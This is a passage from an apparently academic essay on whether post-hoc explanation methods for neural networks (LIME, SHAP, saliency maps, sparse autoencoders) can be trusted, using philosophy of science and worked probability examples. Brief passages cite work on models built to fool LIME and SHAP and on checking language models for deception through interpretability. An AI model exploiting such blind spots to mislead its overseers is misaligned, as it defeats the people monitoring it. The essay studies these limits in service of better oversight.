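Whether a check uses "the same method" as the explainer depends on how broadly the method is described. Alston notes that any source of belief can be described broadly or narrowly. Seeing a tree is a case of recognising a tree, of recognising a nearby tree, and of forming a belief about one's surroundings, and these may differ in reliability. Likewise, "machine learning" covers both a six-rule surrogate and a language model that writes descriptions. Nearly every check that involves a trained model is circular if the source is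 machine learning as a whole, but hardly any check is circular if the source is this one explainer. It is more useful to ask, as Titelbaum does, whether the check could have revealed the error if the explainer were wrong.

Circular support is also harder to excuse for trained explainers than for the senses. People tolerate it for the senses because the only alternative seems to be scepticism. But a trained explainer is not a basic source in Alston's sense, because its descriptions can be checked without it. To check the description "French", a researcher can give the target model the same passage in French and in English and compare the activations. One such comparison won't settle whether the description is right, since the two passages differ in other ways, but it can provide evidence against it.

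An explainer's own output can also provide some evidence about its reliability. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes foolish, dogmatic and benign ways of using a source to judge its own reliability. Using a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls work is foolish, and believing that a witness is reliable only because he says so is dogmatic. But if a witness gives a great deal of testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge him, for example by checking whether he contradicts himself. Similarly, an explainer that describes the same activation as "French" one time and "cooking" the next has probably made a mistake. Looking for such contradictions is a test that the explainer can fail, but passing it is only weak evidence of reliability, because an explainer can be consistently wrong.

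### Trusting an instrument without understanding it

If people had to understand an opaque explainer before trusting it, they would need another explainer for it, and so on. This is the regress behind Hankins's dilemma. The way out, similar to Alston's, is to accept at some point that it is enough for the explainer to work and for people to have evidence that it does. They can get this evidence without knowing how the explainer produces its results, by checking those results in cases where they already know the truth.

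People trusted microscopes in this way for a long time. The philosopher Ian Hacking recounts in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, that no one correctly explained how a microscope works until Ernst Abbe did in 1873. Before that, people rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes, although their theory of the instrument was wrong. For a couple of decades afterwards, makers who relied on experience and trial and error still built better microscopes than Zeiss, which had Abbe's theory. In another of Hacking's examples, researchers made pictures of large molecules with a field emission microscope and at first thought the pictures were in effect shadows, produced by absorption. They turned out to come from diffraction. People went on believing the pictures, and Hacking thinks they were right to.

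In the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules were part of living tissue or a product of the instrument. The globules came from the instrument, so looking again through a microscope with the same defect would presumably have shown them again.

Hacking's main example shows how to do better. A low-powered electron microscope reveals small dots in blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. The dots might have been real, or the microscope might have produced them. Researchers put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. Then they stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed the same squares with a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of photographs. Transmitting electrons and re-emitting light are almost unrelated physical processes,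 so Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Richard Skaer, who ran the study, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the finished photographs.

Two features of Hacking's case, the very detailed agreement and the unrelated physics, carry over poorly to explainers. Two tools that each picked three of twenty input features at random would pick the same three only once in 1,140 attempts on average, so agreement on a specific answer is unlikely to be due to chance. But both tools could still have the same bias. The unrelated physics made that unlikely in Hacking's case. Two trained explainers often have much more in common than electrons and fluorescent dye.

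Microscopists can also look at a grid whose structure they already know because people made it. Someone draws the grid and its letters in pen and ink at a large size, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Through almost any microscope, the tiny grid shows the letters that were drawn. Researchers can't check their methods on a trained network in this way, because nobody drew the structure it learned.

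In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a general form of the answer to the regress, in a position they called *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations, which are also too long for anyone to follow step by step. They held that people can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed uses, and the knowledge of experts. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations properly and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether the results hold when the assumptions change.

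This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could ever rely on an opaque explainer, but most of the evidence it calls for requires known answers, which are hard to get for explainers. Anyone can check a weather simulation's forecast the next day by seeing whether it rained, but there is no comparable check on an explanation of a network. An explainer's past successes are evidence only if somebody could tell which uses succeeded, and experts on a network often know little about its inner workings beyond what they have learned from explainers. Robustness analysis is the exception because it doesn't need known answers, but a result can be robust and still be wrong.

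Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss Durán and Jongsma's related argument that extensive testing partly removes the need to understand how a system works in detail. Schuster and Boge object that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough. An explainer can also pass every test on small models with known workings and then fail on the large model that people care about. Alston defines reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use a source, and people don't normally use most explainers in situations where the answers are known.

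### How much a second tool adds

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what "independent" has to mean. Suppose a claim about a network has a 0.5 probability of being true before testing. A tool returns "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one "yes", the probability that the claim is true is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73.

Now a second tool, with the same rates, also says "yes". Let *a* be the chance that it does so when the claim is true and the first tool has said "yes", and let *b* be the corresponding chance when the claim is false. The new probability is

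0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.3*b*).

If the tools are independent, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, and the probability rises to 0.88. If the second tool always copies the first, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the probability stays at 0.73, even with ten more copies. If the second tool copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent, *a* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and *b* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the probability rises to 0.79.

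Two further cases show which kind of overlap does the damage. In both of them each tool keeps its rates of 0.8 and 0.3.

| How the second tool relates to the first | *a* | *b* | Probability after two "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Always copies it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Copies it half the time | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Same answers on true claims, independent on false ones | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
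| Independent on true claims, same answers on false ones | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Two tools that always agree about true claims but make their mistakes independently are slightly better than fully independent ones. A pair that makes exactly the same mistakes is worse than a single tool, because the second tool always repeats a false "yes" but sometimes fails to repeat a true one. Its "yes" therefore lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.73 to 0.68.

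The important measure is shared error, or how often the second tool confirms a false claim that the first has already accepted. A shared technique is a reason to suspect shared error, but either can occur without the other. Two explainers trained on different data for different tasks might make quite different mistakes, while a trained explainer and a handwritten script might make the same mistake if both use only the target model's outputs.

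Shared error can be measured by counting the false claims for which both tools output "yes". Out of 100 false claims, that count would be about 9 for two independent tools with these rates, 19 or 20 for the half-copying pair, and 30 for the full copies. But this measurement still requires known answers, because somebody must already know that the 100 claims are false.

### Whether agreement among explanation methods shows that they are right

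Two philosophers, Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters, have disagreed about a similar question. Koskinen argued in 2023 that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their results, and that nobody can take this responsibility for an opaque AI system. Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), quoting her at length. In these quotations, she says that someone must be able to explain, when asked, the criteria behind individual classifications. She denies that post-hoc explanations meet this demand, because they don't give other researchers what they need to evaluate a result. When a program has classified a very large data set, such explanations also don't make it possible, even in theory, to check whether its decisions were acceptable.

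Peters thinks this makes developers sound more helpless than they are. He lists six kinds of check, one of which is whether different methods agree. If SHAP, LIME (a method that fits a simple surrogate around a single input) and Grad-CAM (a kind of saliency map) all highlight similar features, he says, this can increase confidence in those features. Developers can also compare explanations of several models trained on the same data, mask the highlighted features to see whether the target model does worse, change particular features to see how the output changes, add noise, or make small changes to the highlighted features. He grants that no single method is foolproof, but thinks using many together can provide strong validation.

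By the calculation above, Peters is right that agreement between methods usually makes an explanation more probable. How much more depends on how different the methods' errors are, and LIME and SHAP are not very different. Both typically alter the input and record how the output changes, so a model that behaved unusually on altered inputs could cause both to give misleading explanations. Peters cites a 2020 paper on this problem, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Slack and colleagues.

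The masking test adds more because it checks the explanation against the target model. If the model does just as well without the supposedly important features, that counts against the explanation, no matter how many methods agreed on it. By contrast, Peters describes developers who use SHAP to find features with little influence, remove them, retrain the model, and then apply SHAP again to confirm the changes. This is close to Roxanne's notebook, though it isn't strictly a no-lose investigation, since the second round could produce a surprise. But if SHAP misjudges a certain kind of feature, it may well do so both times. The retrained model's accuracy would be better evidence, though still imperfect, since the model might have learned to get the same information from other features.

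The remaining disagreement is largely about how much certainty to demand. Koskinen wants someone who can answer for each classification, and Peters replies that scientists always work with some uncertainty and that trust comes in degrees. Peters's position is more plausible as an account of how science works. But he also requires explanations to be "sufficiently faithful" and lets developers and scientists decide what that means in each case. They can hardly do so without a way to measure faithfulness, and agreement between methods doesn't measure it.

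### Criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge try to specify what kind of agreement should count. They start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies", and they note that SHAP and LIME have rarely agreed in some studies. They propose two criteria, one for comparing methods and one for each method by itself.

Let *X*(*z*) be the explanation that one method gives for a case *z*, which consists of an input and the model's output. Let *Y*(*z*) be another method's explanation, converted to the same form, and let *d* measure how far apart two explanations are. *Explanatory robustness* requires that *d*(*X*(*z*), *Y*(*z*)) is small, so that the methods agree about the same case, and that *d*(*X*(*z*), *Y*(*z′*)) is large when *z* and *z′* are clearly different cases. Without the second requirement, two methods that gave the same explanation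 for every case would meet the definition. Schuster and Boge allow rare exceptions to the second requirement because different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation.

*Explanation method robustness* likewise requires a single method to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Schuster and Boge want every method to pass this test before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence, because methods that are individually erratic or insensitive might agree by accident. Both criteria also apply to explanations of whole models, so a method should explain clearly different models differently.

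Several known failures fit this scheme. Adding a constant to all the inputs can change a saliency map even when the network's predictions stay the same, so the method explains similar cases differently. The maps that looked the same for trained and random parameters have the opposite fault, since they explained very different models in the same way. Schuster and Boge also mention a case from Cynthia Rudin in which two radically different predictions had highly similar saliency maps.

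A plain edge detector draws the outlines in a photograph and ignores the network, yet it would pass both criteria if tested only with different photographs. Its drawings are similar for similar photographs and different for different ones, and two edge detectors would also agree with each other on the right photographs. To expose them, a tester would have to keep the photograph and change the network, or ask for explanations of two different predictions about the same photograph. The criteria include such comparisons, which provide most of their power to detect explainers that ignore the network.

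An explainer that describes what *most* language models would do with a given text would be harder to detect. Its descriptions would vary with the text and agree with those of another such explainer, and they might even differ between a trained network and a random one. They could still be wrong about whatever is peculiar to the target model, which is often what people want to know.

Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They have run no experiments of their own, and they say the failures they cite show only that an explanation is untrustworthy if it violates their criteria. Future tests in which the correct explanation is known could measure how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being correct. Until then, the criteria are better for rejecting explanations than for accepting them.

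### Brains that study brains

In much of science, researchers share a method with what they study. Neuroscientists use brains to study brains, psychologists rely on their own memories while they run experiments on memory, and people use scientific methods to find out where scientific methods go wrong. They seem to learn something from this, which would be impossible if sharing a method were enough to prevent understanding.

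Peters uses a version of this point against Koskinen. He says that scientists' minds are opaque too, and that irrelevant features can influence their judgements without their noticing. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust a scientist. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in a certain region and says that she has trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. That seems like a good justification, and Peters thinks that an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation could in principle offer the same.

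The neuroradiologist's record of recognising Alzheimer's disease could justify trusting her diagnosis, but it doesn't show that she is good at saying how she reaches it. In the same way, a model's accuracy is a reason to trust its outputs, but it isn't evidence that SHAP has found the features that produced them. Peters may well be right that scientists can trust some opaque models, but that doesn't settle whether they should believe an explanation of such a model.

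The comparison with brains also suggests that the study of brains works because researchers can check people's judgments against something other than those judgments. A psychologist studying memory tests people on a list of words she wrote, so she knows which words were on it, instead of just asking them how good their memories are. When people judge their own understanding without such a check, they can be badly wrong, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants were about zippers and can openers. But the same brains that produced this illusion of understanding could detect it once they had something to compare it with.

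Some circularity is unavoidable, because every check ends with a person looking at a result and reasoning about it. But this is equally true for a handwritten explainer, so it is no reason to distrust trained explainers in particular. The comparison doesn't affect the argument from research practice, which doesn't depend on a shared method. Neuroscientists would also be unreliable if they kept whichever theory of the brain came with the most attractive picture.

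## What a partial or simplified explanation can give

Any explanation of a large network that a person can read leaves nearly everything out. A *partial* explanation makes a few claims about the network and leaves out the rest, so all its claims may be true. A *simplified* explanation gives an answer for every case but gets some cases wrong. "Postcode affects this bank's decisions" is partial. "The bank approves everyone who earns more than 30,000" is simplified if the bank's program makes exceptions. People who argue about post-hoc explanation often fail to distinguish the two, although an explanation that is true but incomplete supports quite different conclusions from one that is partly false.

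### How LIME works

The usual example in these arguments is LIME, the method that fits a simple surrogate around a single input. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. To explain why a lending model refused one applicant, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of her application, with a different income here and a different debt there. (For a photograph, it greys out patches.)
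2. It runs the target model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a closeness score, which is higher the less the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs. Errors on close copies count for more.
5. It reports the coefficients of that sum as the importance of each feature.

In symbols, let *f* be the target model, *g* a candidate simple model, *z* an altered copy and π(*z*) its closeness score. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

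Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over all the copies and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for using many features. The first term is a squared error, like the loss in the one-parameter model, so LIME shares a technique with the networks it explains. The second term keeps the result short enough to read.

Suppose a lending model scores applicants by taking their income in thousands, capped at 40, and subtracting twice their debts in thousands. An applicant who earns 38 thousand and owes 5 thousand scores 28. If LIME varies her income and debts by at most 2 thousand each, it fits a simple model with coefficients of 1 for income and −2 for debts, which matches the lending model exactly on every altered copy of her data. But if she follows the simple model and takes a job that pays 50 thousand, her score rises by 2 points instead of the 12 it predicts.

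Now suppose the copies have incomes of 18, 28, 38, 48 and 58, all weighted equally. The income coefficient drops to 0.56. Each coefficient is right for its own neighbourhood, but a reader who sees only the coefficient can't tell how large that neighbourhood was. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, reports that much of the criticism of LIME is about how to choose the neighbourhood.

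LIME also has a well-known success, which Zerilli describes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that told wolves from huskies, and found that the model was using the snow in the picture. The wolf photographs in its training set generally had snow in the background. Knowing that the model treats snow as evidence of a wolf explains only part of how it works, but is enough to justify distrusting it on a photograph of a husky in snow.

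### Why a simpler model must sometimes be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, who thinks people should use simple models in the first place, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in 2019. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, in a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. She argued that if an explanation completely matched what the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

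This argument is a good one when applied to surrogates. If a bank had a surrogate short enough to read that gave the same output as its network for every possible applicant, it could use the surrogate and delete the network. So if the bank needs the network, either no such surrogate exists, and any readable one must differ from the network for at least one applicant, or one exists but nobody can find it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that finding explanations of this sort is typically NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every large case.

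The argument requires the surrogate to be wrong sometimes, but one error in a million applicants would be enough. It also doesn't apply to partial explanations. "Snow counts towards wolf" doesn't classify anything, so it can be true without making the model unnecessary. And a surrogate for one neighbourhood can be exactly right there, as LIME's was for small changes to the loan application.

### The rationalization objection and the idealization reply

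A second worry, close to Norvig's, is that a surrogate only rationalises the target model's output. The philosopher Will Fleisher, from whom Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take the idea that an explanation is a "model of a model", sets out what he considers the best version:

1. The explanation is a model that doesn't compute the same function as the target model.
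2. Its fidelity is imperfect.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises for much the same reason as Rudin. He rejects the third because many respected scientific models have both defects. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and didn't attract one another. Real molecules do both, and the law's predictions are slightly off, but a student who learns it comes to understand something new about gases.

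His other example departs further from the facts. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that fails to find a meal may get regurgitated blood from another. Biologists use a repeated game, in which players do best by returning favours, to explain how this sharing could evolve. The model assumes that bats always interact in pairs, that they reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which would otherwise hide the long-run advantage of sharing.

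Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealizations*, and Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow. When LIME greys out a patch of a photograph, this indicates that the patch makes no important difference, much as the gas law indicates that attraction between molecules can be ignored. And because LIME considers only small changes, it identifies those an applicant could make.

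This refutes the third premise, because a model can be false in both ways and still give understanding. But it doesn't show that a particular surrogate is more like the gas law than like a bad theory, which can also be simple and leave things out. Fleisher agrees that simplicity alone proves little. He also admits that different explainers often give conflicting results and may not yet be well supported in many of their uses.

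### Knowing what was left out

A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it leaves out the attraction between molecules and the space they occupy. Van der Waals's more accurate equation includes both, so she can calculate the size of the error. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C, the ideal law overestimates the pressure by about half a per cent in a 22.4-litre vessel and by about 13 per cent in a one-litre vessel. She can therefore rely on the law only when the gas is thin.

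Someone who uses LIME on an opaque model has no such list of omissions. If LIME gives a feature a coefficient of zero, the feature may have no influence, may matter only when it changes a lot, or may have an effect that depends on another feature. Suppose a model approves applicants who have exactly one of a mortgage and a car loan. If the four possible combinations count equally, the best weighted sum gives both features a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone, although these two features decide every case. The user could detect this problem from the poor fit, but would get no such warning from a surrogate that fits well for the wrong reason.

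Oh argues that an approximate explanation can keep its value provided its users have "awareness of departure", meaning that they know where and how it diverges from the truth. For a surrogate, people can easily get part of this knowledge by running the surrogate and the target model on a million inputs and listing the ones on which the outputs differ. But this won't reveal the cases in which both models give the same output for different reasons. Oh calls truth within acknowledged limits "bounded factivity", and he concedes that he has not made it measurable.

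Fleisher anticipates a version of this complaint. He replies that scientists are in the same position with bats and the climate, which they can understand only through models, and that people should judge explainers as they judge other scientific models, by how well they predict and explain. That standard is fair, but the gas law meets it because people have compressed gases and measured what happened, rather than only checking that the law matched gases as they found them. A trained network is easier to experiment on than a gas, since anyone who can run it can change one feature and look at the output. The comparison with science therefore supports an explainer that has passed such experiments, but gives little support to one that has only matched the target model's outputs on existing records.

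### Short explanations that predict

Zerilli defends simplified explanations differently, by asking what people need when they want to know whether a decision was justified. If a town council bans tall buildings, publishing the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority would be much more useful than publishing scans of its members' brains during the vote. He argues that people accept this kind of explanation from human officials, and that a machine doing an official's job should normally have to meet the same standard.

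Zerilli holds that an explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with new inputs considerably better than chance. Such an explanation may be highly idealized, and it needn't describe the underlying calculation. Prediction alone would not be enough, since anyone with a copy of the system could do that. He makes an exception for malfunctions, which engineers may be unable to repair without knowing much more about the system.

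An explanation can meet this standard even if it is partly misleading. In one of his examples, a program that predicts reoffending doesn't use race, but it does use criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. He says an explanation that gives race as the reason for a high score would be "in some measure misleading" but valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would be picking up a real connection.

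Suppose a simplified explanation accurately predicts a program's scores for prisoners by using race, although the program itself does not. The explanation would be valuable to someone studying how scores differ between groups. But it would mislead a prisoner who wants to challenge her own score, because she would wrongly infer that the program would have given a white prisoner with the same record a lower one. It would also mislead officials who tried to change the scores by removing race from the program. Whether an explanation's predictive accuracy is enough therefore depends on what people need to predict.

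### Whether a network can be too complex to explain

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that making a phenomenon more complex doesn't make it less explainable, a claim they call the indefeasibility thesis. On one of the traditional accounts they rely on, explaining something means deducing it from laws and particular facts. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball rolls across a table from the law that magnets attract iron and steel and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near. Replacing a law with a hundred smaller laws that together imply it makes the explanation harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid.

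Erasmus and colleagues think one can explain why a network labelled an image "cat" by listing all its weights, its connections and the numbers in the image, and deducing the label. They admit that nobody may understand the resulting explanation. In their view, complexity makes a network harder to understand without making it less explainable, and people who say that accurate models are less explainable have confused explanation with understanding.

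Páez replies that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anyone knows them, since every output has causes, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of those causes. The charge of triviality does not apply, because Erasmus and colleagues explicitly reject the first meaning and say they are concerned with the explanations that scientists give. The dispute is therefore about whether the long deduction counts as such an explanation.

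Páez has several reasons for thinking that it doesn't. One is that nobody can verify which parameters the hidden layers use, because many different settings would do equally well on the training data. This seems mistaken for any model whose file is available, because the file contains exactly one setting and anyone can read it, even if the training data doesn't single it out. His better objection is that Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights is a collection of particular facts about one artefact. Even this isn't decisive, because the list also determines the network's output for every input it has never received, which an ordinary summary of past data doesn't do.

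The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Printing a network's billion parameters at a thousand to a page would take a million pages, and neither side thinks that reading them would produce understanding. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning such an explanation into a more understandable one. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and talk about "understandable AI". Either way, people need a short extract from something very long, and need to know whether it is a good one.

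In 1981 the philosopher Peter Railton imagined an *ideal explanatory text* that would set out everything relevant to why an event happened, including every law and every step. Scientists never write such a text in full, but Railton held that a statement explains an event to the extent that it gives information about the ideal text, so a fragment can explain something. The million printed pages of a network's calculation are unusually close to an ideal text. "Postcode affects the decision" is a fragment because it rules out every version of the text in which postcode plays no part.

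### A surrogate that agrees in 95 per cent of cases

In a hypothetical example, a lending model uses only an applicant's postcode. An analyst fits a surrogate that uses only income to the records of 1,000 applicants. Well-paid people mostly live in the districts that the model favours, so the two features lead to the same decision in 950 cases.

The surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent. It is wrong in the other 50 cases because income and postcode point to different decisions in exactly those cases. The analyst could easily miss this, since if she checks 20 cases at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that the surrogate and the lending model agree on all of them.

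Suppose the model refuses a loan to a badly paid applicant from an unfavoured district, and she asks what she could do to get one. According to the surrogate, moving house would make no difference and a better-paid job would get her the loan. Both answers are wrong. The surrogate fails worst on the questions that people most want an explanation to answer. As with the rule about car ownership, its high fidelity does not reveal this failure.

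A colleague takes one refused application, changes only the postcode, and finds that the model now approves it. She concludes that postcode matters. This claim is much narrower than the surrogate's. It doesn't show which postcodes the model favours or whether income matters as well, so she can't use it to predict decisions in general. But it is true, and in Railton's terms it is a fragment of the ideal text, which the surrogate is not. It is also more useful than the surrogate. She can tell the applicant that her address may have counted against her, and she can ask the bank why it should.

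LIME would do better than the analyst's surrogate here. If it changed income and postcode separately, the two would no longer be linked in the altered copies, and postcode would get all the weight. But LIME would be running the model on applicants who hardly exist, such as rich people in poor districts, and its explanation could be misleading if the model's outputs for them were odd.

The example also raises a difficulty for Páez, who thinks surrogates are the best way to understand a network. He calls them "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and says that a person who uses one correctly shows that she understands how the parts of the target model work. But the analyst could use her income rule perfectly, and work out what it implies for any salary, without understanding the lending model at all. To show that she understands the lending model, she would have to succeed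 in dealing with the model itself.

Páez reports some studies that measured this sort of success. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that saliency maps gave people "very limited help" in anticipating a network's output for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a system's advice. People who learned only how a different situation would have changed the advice did no better than people who received no explanation. Those who received rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided a case, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Páez takes this as support for rules and decision trees, but the support is modest, since even the rules produced only partial understanding.

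### Suggesting a hypothesis

Scientists can also use an explainer to get ideas about the world. Oh defends post-hoc methods mainly for this purpose, and his example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several explainers to find which parts of the images mattered. Much research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures. The explainers also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found it significantly smaller in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

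Oh regards this as a real contribution to understanding the disease. It is one because someone with a microscope can measure the distance between cells without using the network, so the result would stand even if the explainers had been wrong about what the network was doing. A hypothesis can therefore safely come from an unreliable source if someone tests it by other means. The further idea that fat cells send signals that disturb their neighbours is still a conjecture.

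Two years later Oh and Jin stated the limit more strictly. They argue that even a perfect explanation of a model that predicts perfectly need not reveal how the phenomenon works, though scientists often assume that a faithful explanation of a good model does. Two models could both predict a disease without error, one by steps that correspond to the course of the disease and the other by unrelated steps that happen to give the same results. A faithful explanation would be true of the disease only for the first model. A scientist who had only one of the models, its perfect record and a perfect explanation of it couldn't tell which model she had.

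She could try to avoid this by building only models whose structure follows the known causes of the disease. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge of the causes would then come from her, not from the explanation. They conclude that explanations of models can support candidate hypotheses about the world, but only with outside help, such as an existing theory or an experiment. This conclusion is narrower than Oh's original defence sounds, but it fits the diabetes study well.

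### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Partial explanations are most useful for finding faults, because one example is enough to show that a fault exists. Oh and Jin describe a case involving networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps for these networks, and some maps highlighted the small letters that radiographers put on an image to mark left and right. The maps alone didn't prove that the networks used the letters, so the researchers swapped the letters between images of infected and uninfected patients. The outputs changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

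The researchers established this without explaining the rest of the network. They used the saliency map to decide where to look and the swap to confirm what they found, so it didn't matter much whether saliency maps are reliable in general. An unreliable explainer may waste time with false leads, but it can't make the swap succeed.

Showing that a network has no fault of a certain kind is much harder, since the claim covers everything the explanation omits. The colleague who found that postcode matters can't conclude that income doesn't. An application form with only 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways, and the model might do something unacceptable on a few of them.

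An explainer can therefore be very good at finding faults but very poor at ruling them out. Suppose that half of all lending models have a certain fault, and that an explainer flags 40 per cent of the faulty models and 2 per cent of the sound ones. Of the models it flags, 95 per cent are faulty, which is an excellent reason to take a flagged model out of use. But 38 per cent of the models it doesn't flag are faulty too, which is not much better than the 50 per cent we would assume without the explainer.

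Hankins's dilemma leaves room for this use, because his doubt was about certifying good systems, not identifying bad ones. Such an explainer can help a good deal in rejecting bad systems, but it is of little help to someone who has to sign a statement that a system is safe.

More testing doesn't always help. Oh and Jin imagine a network that is supposed to detect a disease but instead responds to how radiographers position the patient. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital where anyone can test the network, it will pass every test. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would reveal the problem, but none turns up in these hospitals, so someone would have to position a patient that way deliberately or alter an image. To do that, they must already suspect that positioning matters.

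That example is about whether a model has learned the disease. Checking whether a surrogate has captured a model is usually easier, because the analyst can make up the deciding case herself. She can simply submit a made-up application with a high income and an unfavoured postcode to the lending model. But she too can separate only the features she has thought of, and an explainer that omits a feature won't prompt her to consider it.

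Partial knowledge could rule out a fault if there were a limit on what the unexplained part can do. If an applicant is 5 points above the threshold for approval, and the features nobody has explained can change her score by at most 2 points, the model will approve her whatever those features do. Engineers rely on such limits. They don't need to describe the crystals in a bridge's steel to show that the bridge will stand, because the crystals affect it only through a few measurable quantities.

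*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum post, suggests that networks might have a similar separation between small-scale detail and large-scale behaviour. Deception would be a large-scale behaviour, so people might be able to check a language model for it at every word without understanding each neuron. The post calls this only a "plausible myth", with less than an even chance of being true, and adds that such a separation may be hard to prove. Until someone proves it or measures the limit, finding no deception in the explained part of a network is little evidence that the rest is free of it.

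## Testing explanation methods on known answers and on random models

Researchers can't check an explanation of an ordinary trained network against a known answer, but they can test an explanation method on networks where they know something about what it should find. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, and researchers know how a network works if they planted the mechanism themselves. With an ordinary network, they can check an explanation's predictions and count how many rival explanations make the same ones. Random networks are a sensible place to start because they take almost no effort to make, and there is little reason to try a harder test on a method that fails on them.

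### Saliency maps on a randomized network

Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Been Kim, the researcher Hankins was writing about when he set out his dilemma, published the best-known version of this test in 2018. They made saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and made the maps again. They continued towards the input, layer by layer, until the whole network was random. They also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that shows what the network has learned should look quite different after either change.

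Randomizing the layers nearest the output changed the maps made from the plain slope of the output, and it changed Grad-CAM's maps too. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the slope method that gives cleaner pictures. A network can't classify anything without the trained weights in those layers, so a map that stays the same without them can't show why the network chose its answer.

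Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a map that depends on the model's parameters may depend on them in the wrong way. Similarly, a thermometer whose reading rises as the room gets warmer may still be off by ten degrees.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In recent years researchers have used the same test on sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations down into entries from a long dictionary. These exist because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents many more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of neuron values, and the layer can hold so many because only a few are present at any one time. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to undo the mixing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity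 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers run the target model on a large amount of text and record the activation *x*, a list of *n* numbers, at one layer.
2. An encoder multiplies *x* by weights, adds constants and turns negative results into zeros. This gives *m* coefficients *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, where *m* is often 16 to 64 times *n*.
3. A decoder multiplies each coefficient *z*ⱼ by a dictionary entry *d*ⱼ, which is itself a list of *n* numbers. The sum of the results, plus a constant, is the reconstruction *x̂*.
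4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to lower the average, over all the recorded activations, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|.

The first term is a squared error, as in the one-parameter model. The second is a penalty of strength λ that pushes most coefficients to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients. Afterwards a person or a language model names an entry by reading the passages in which it is most active.

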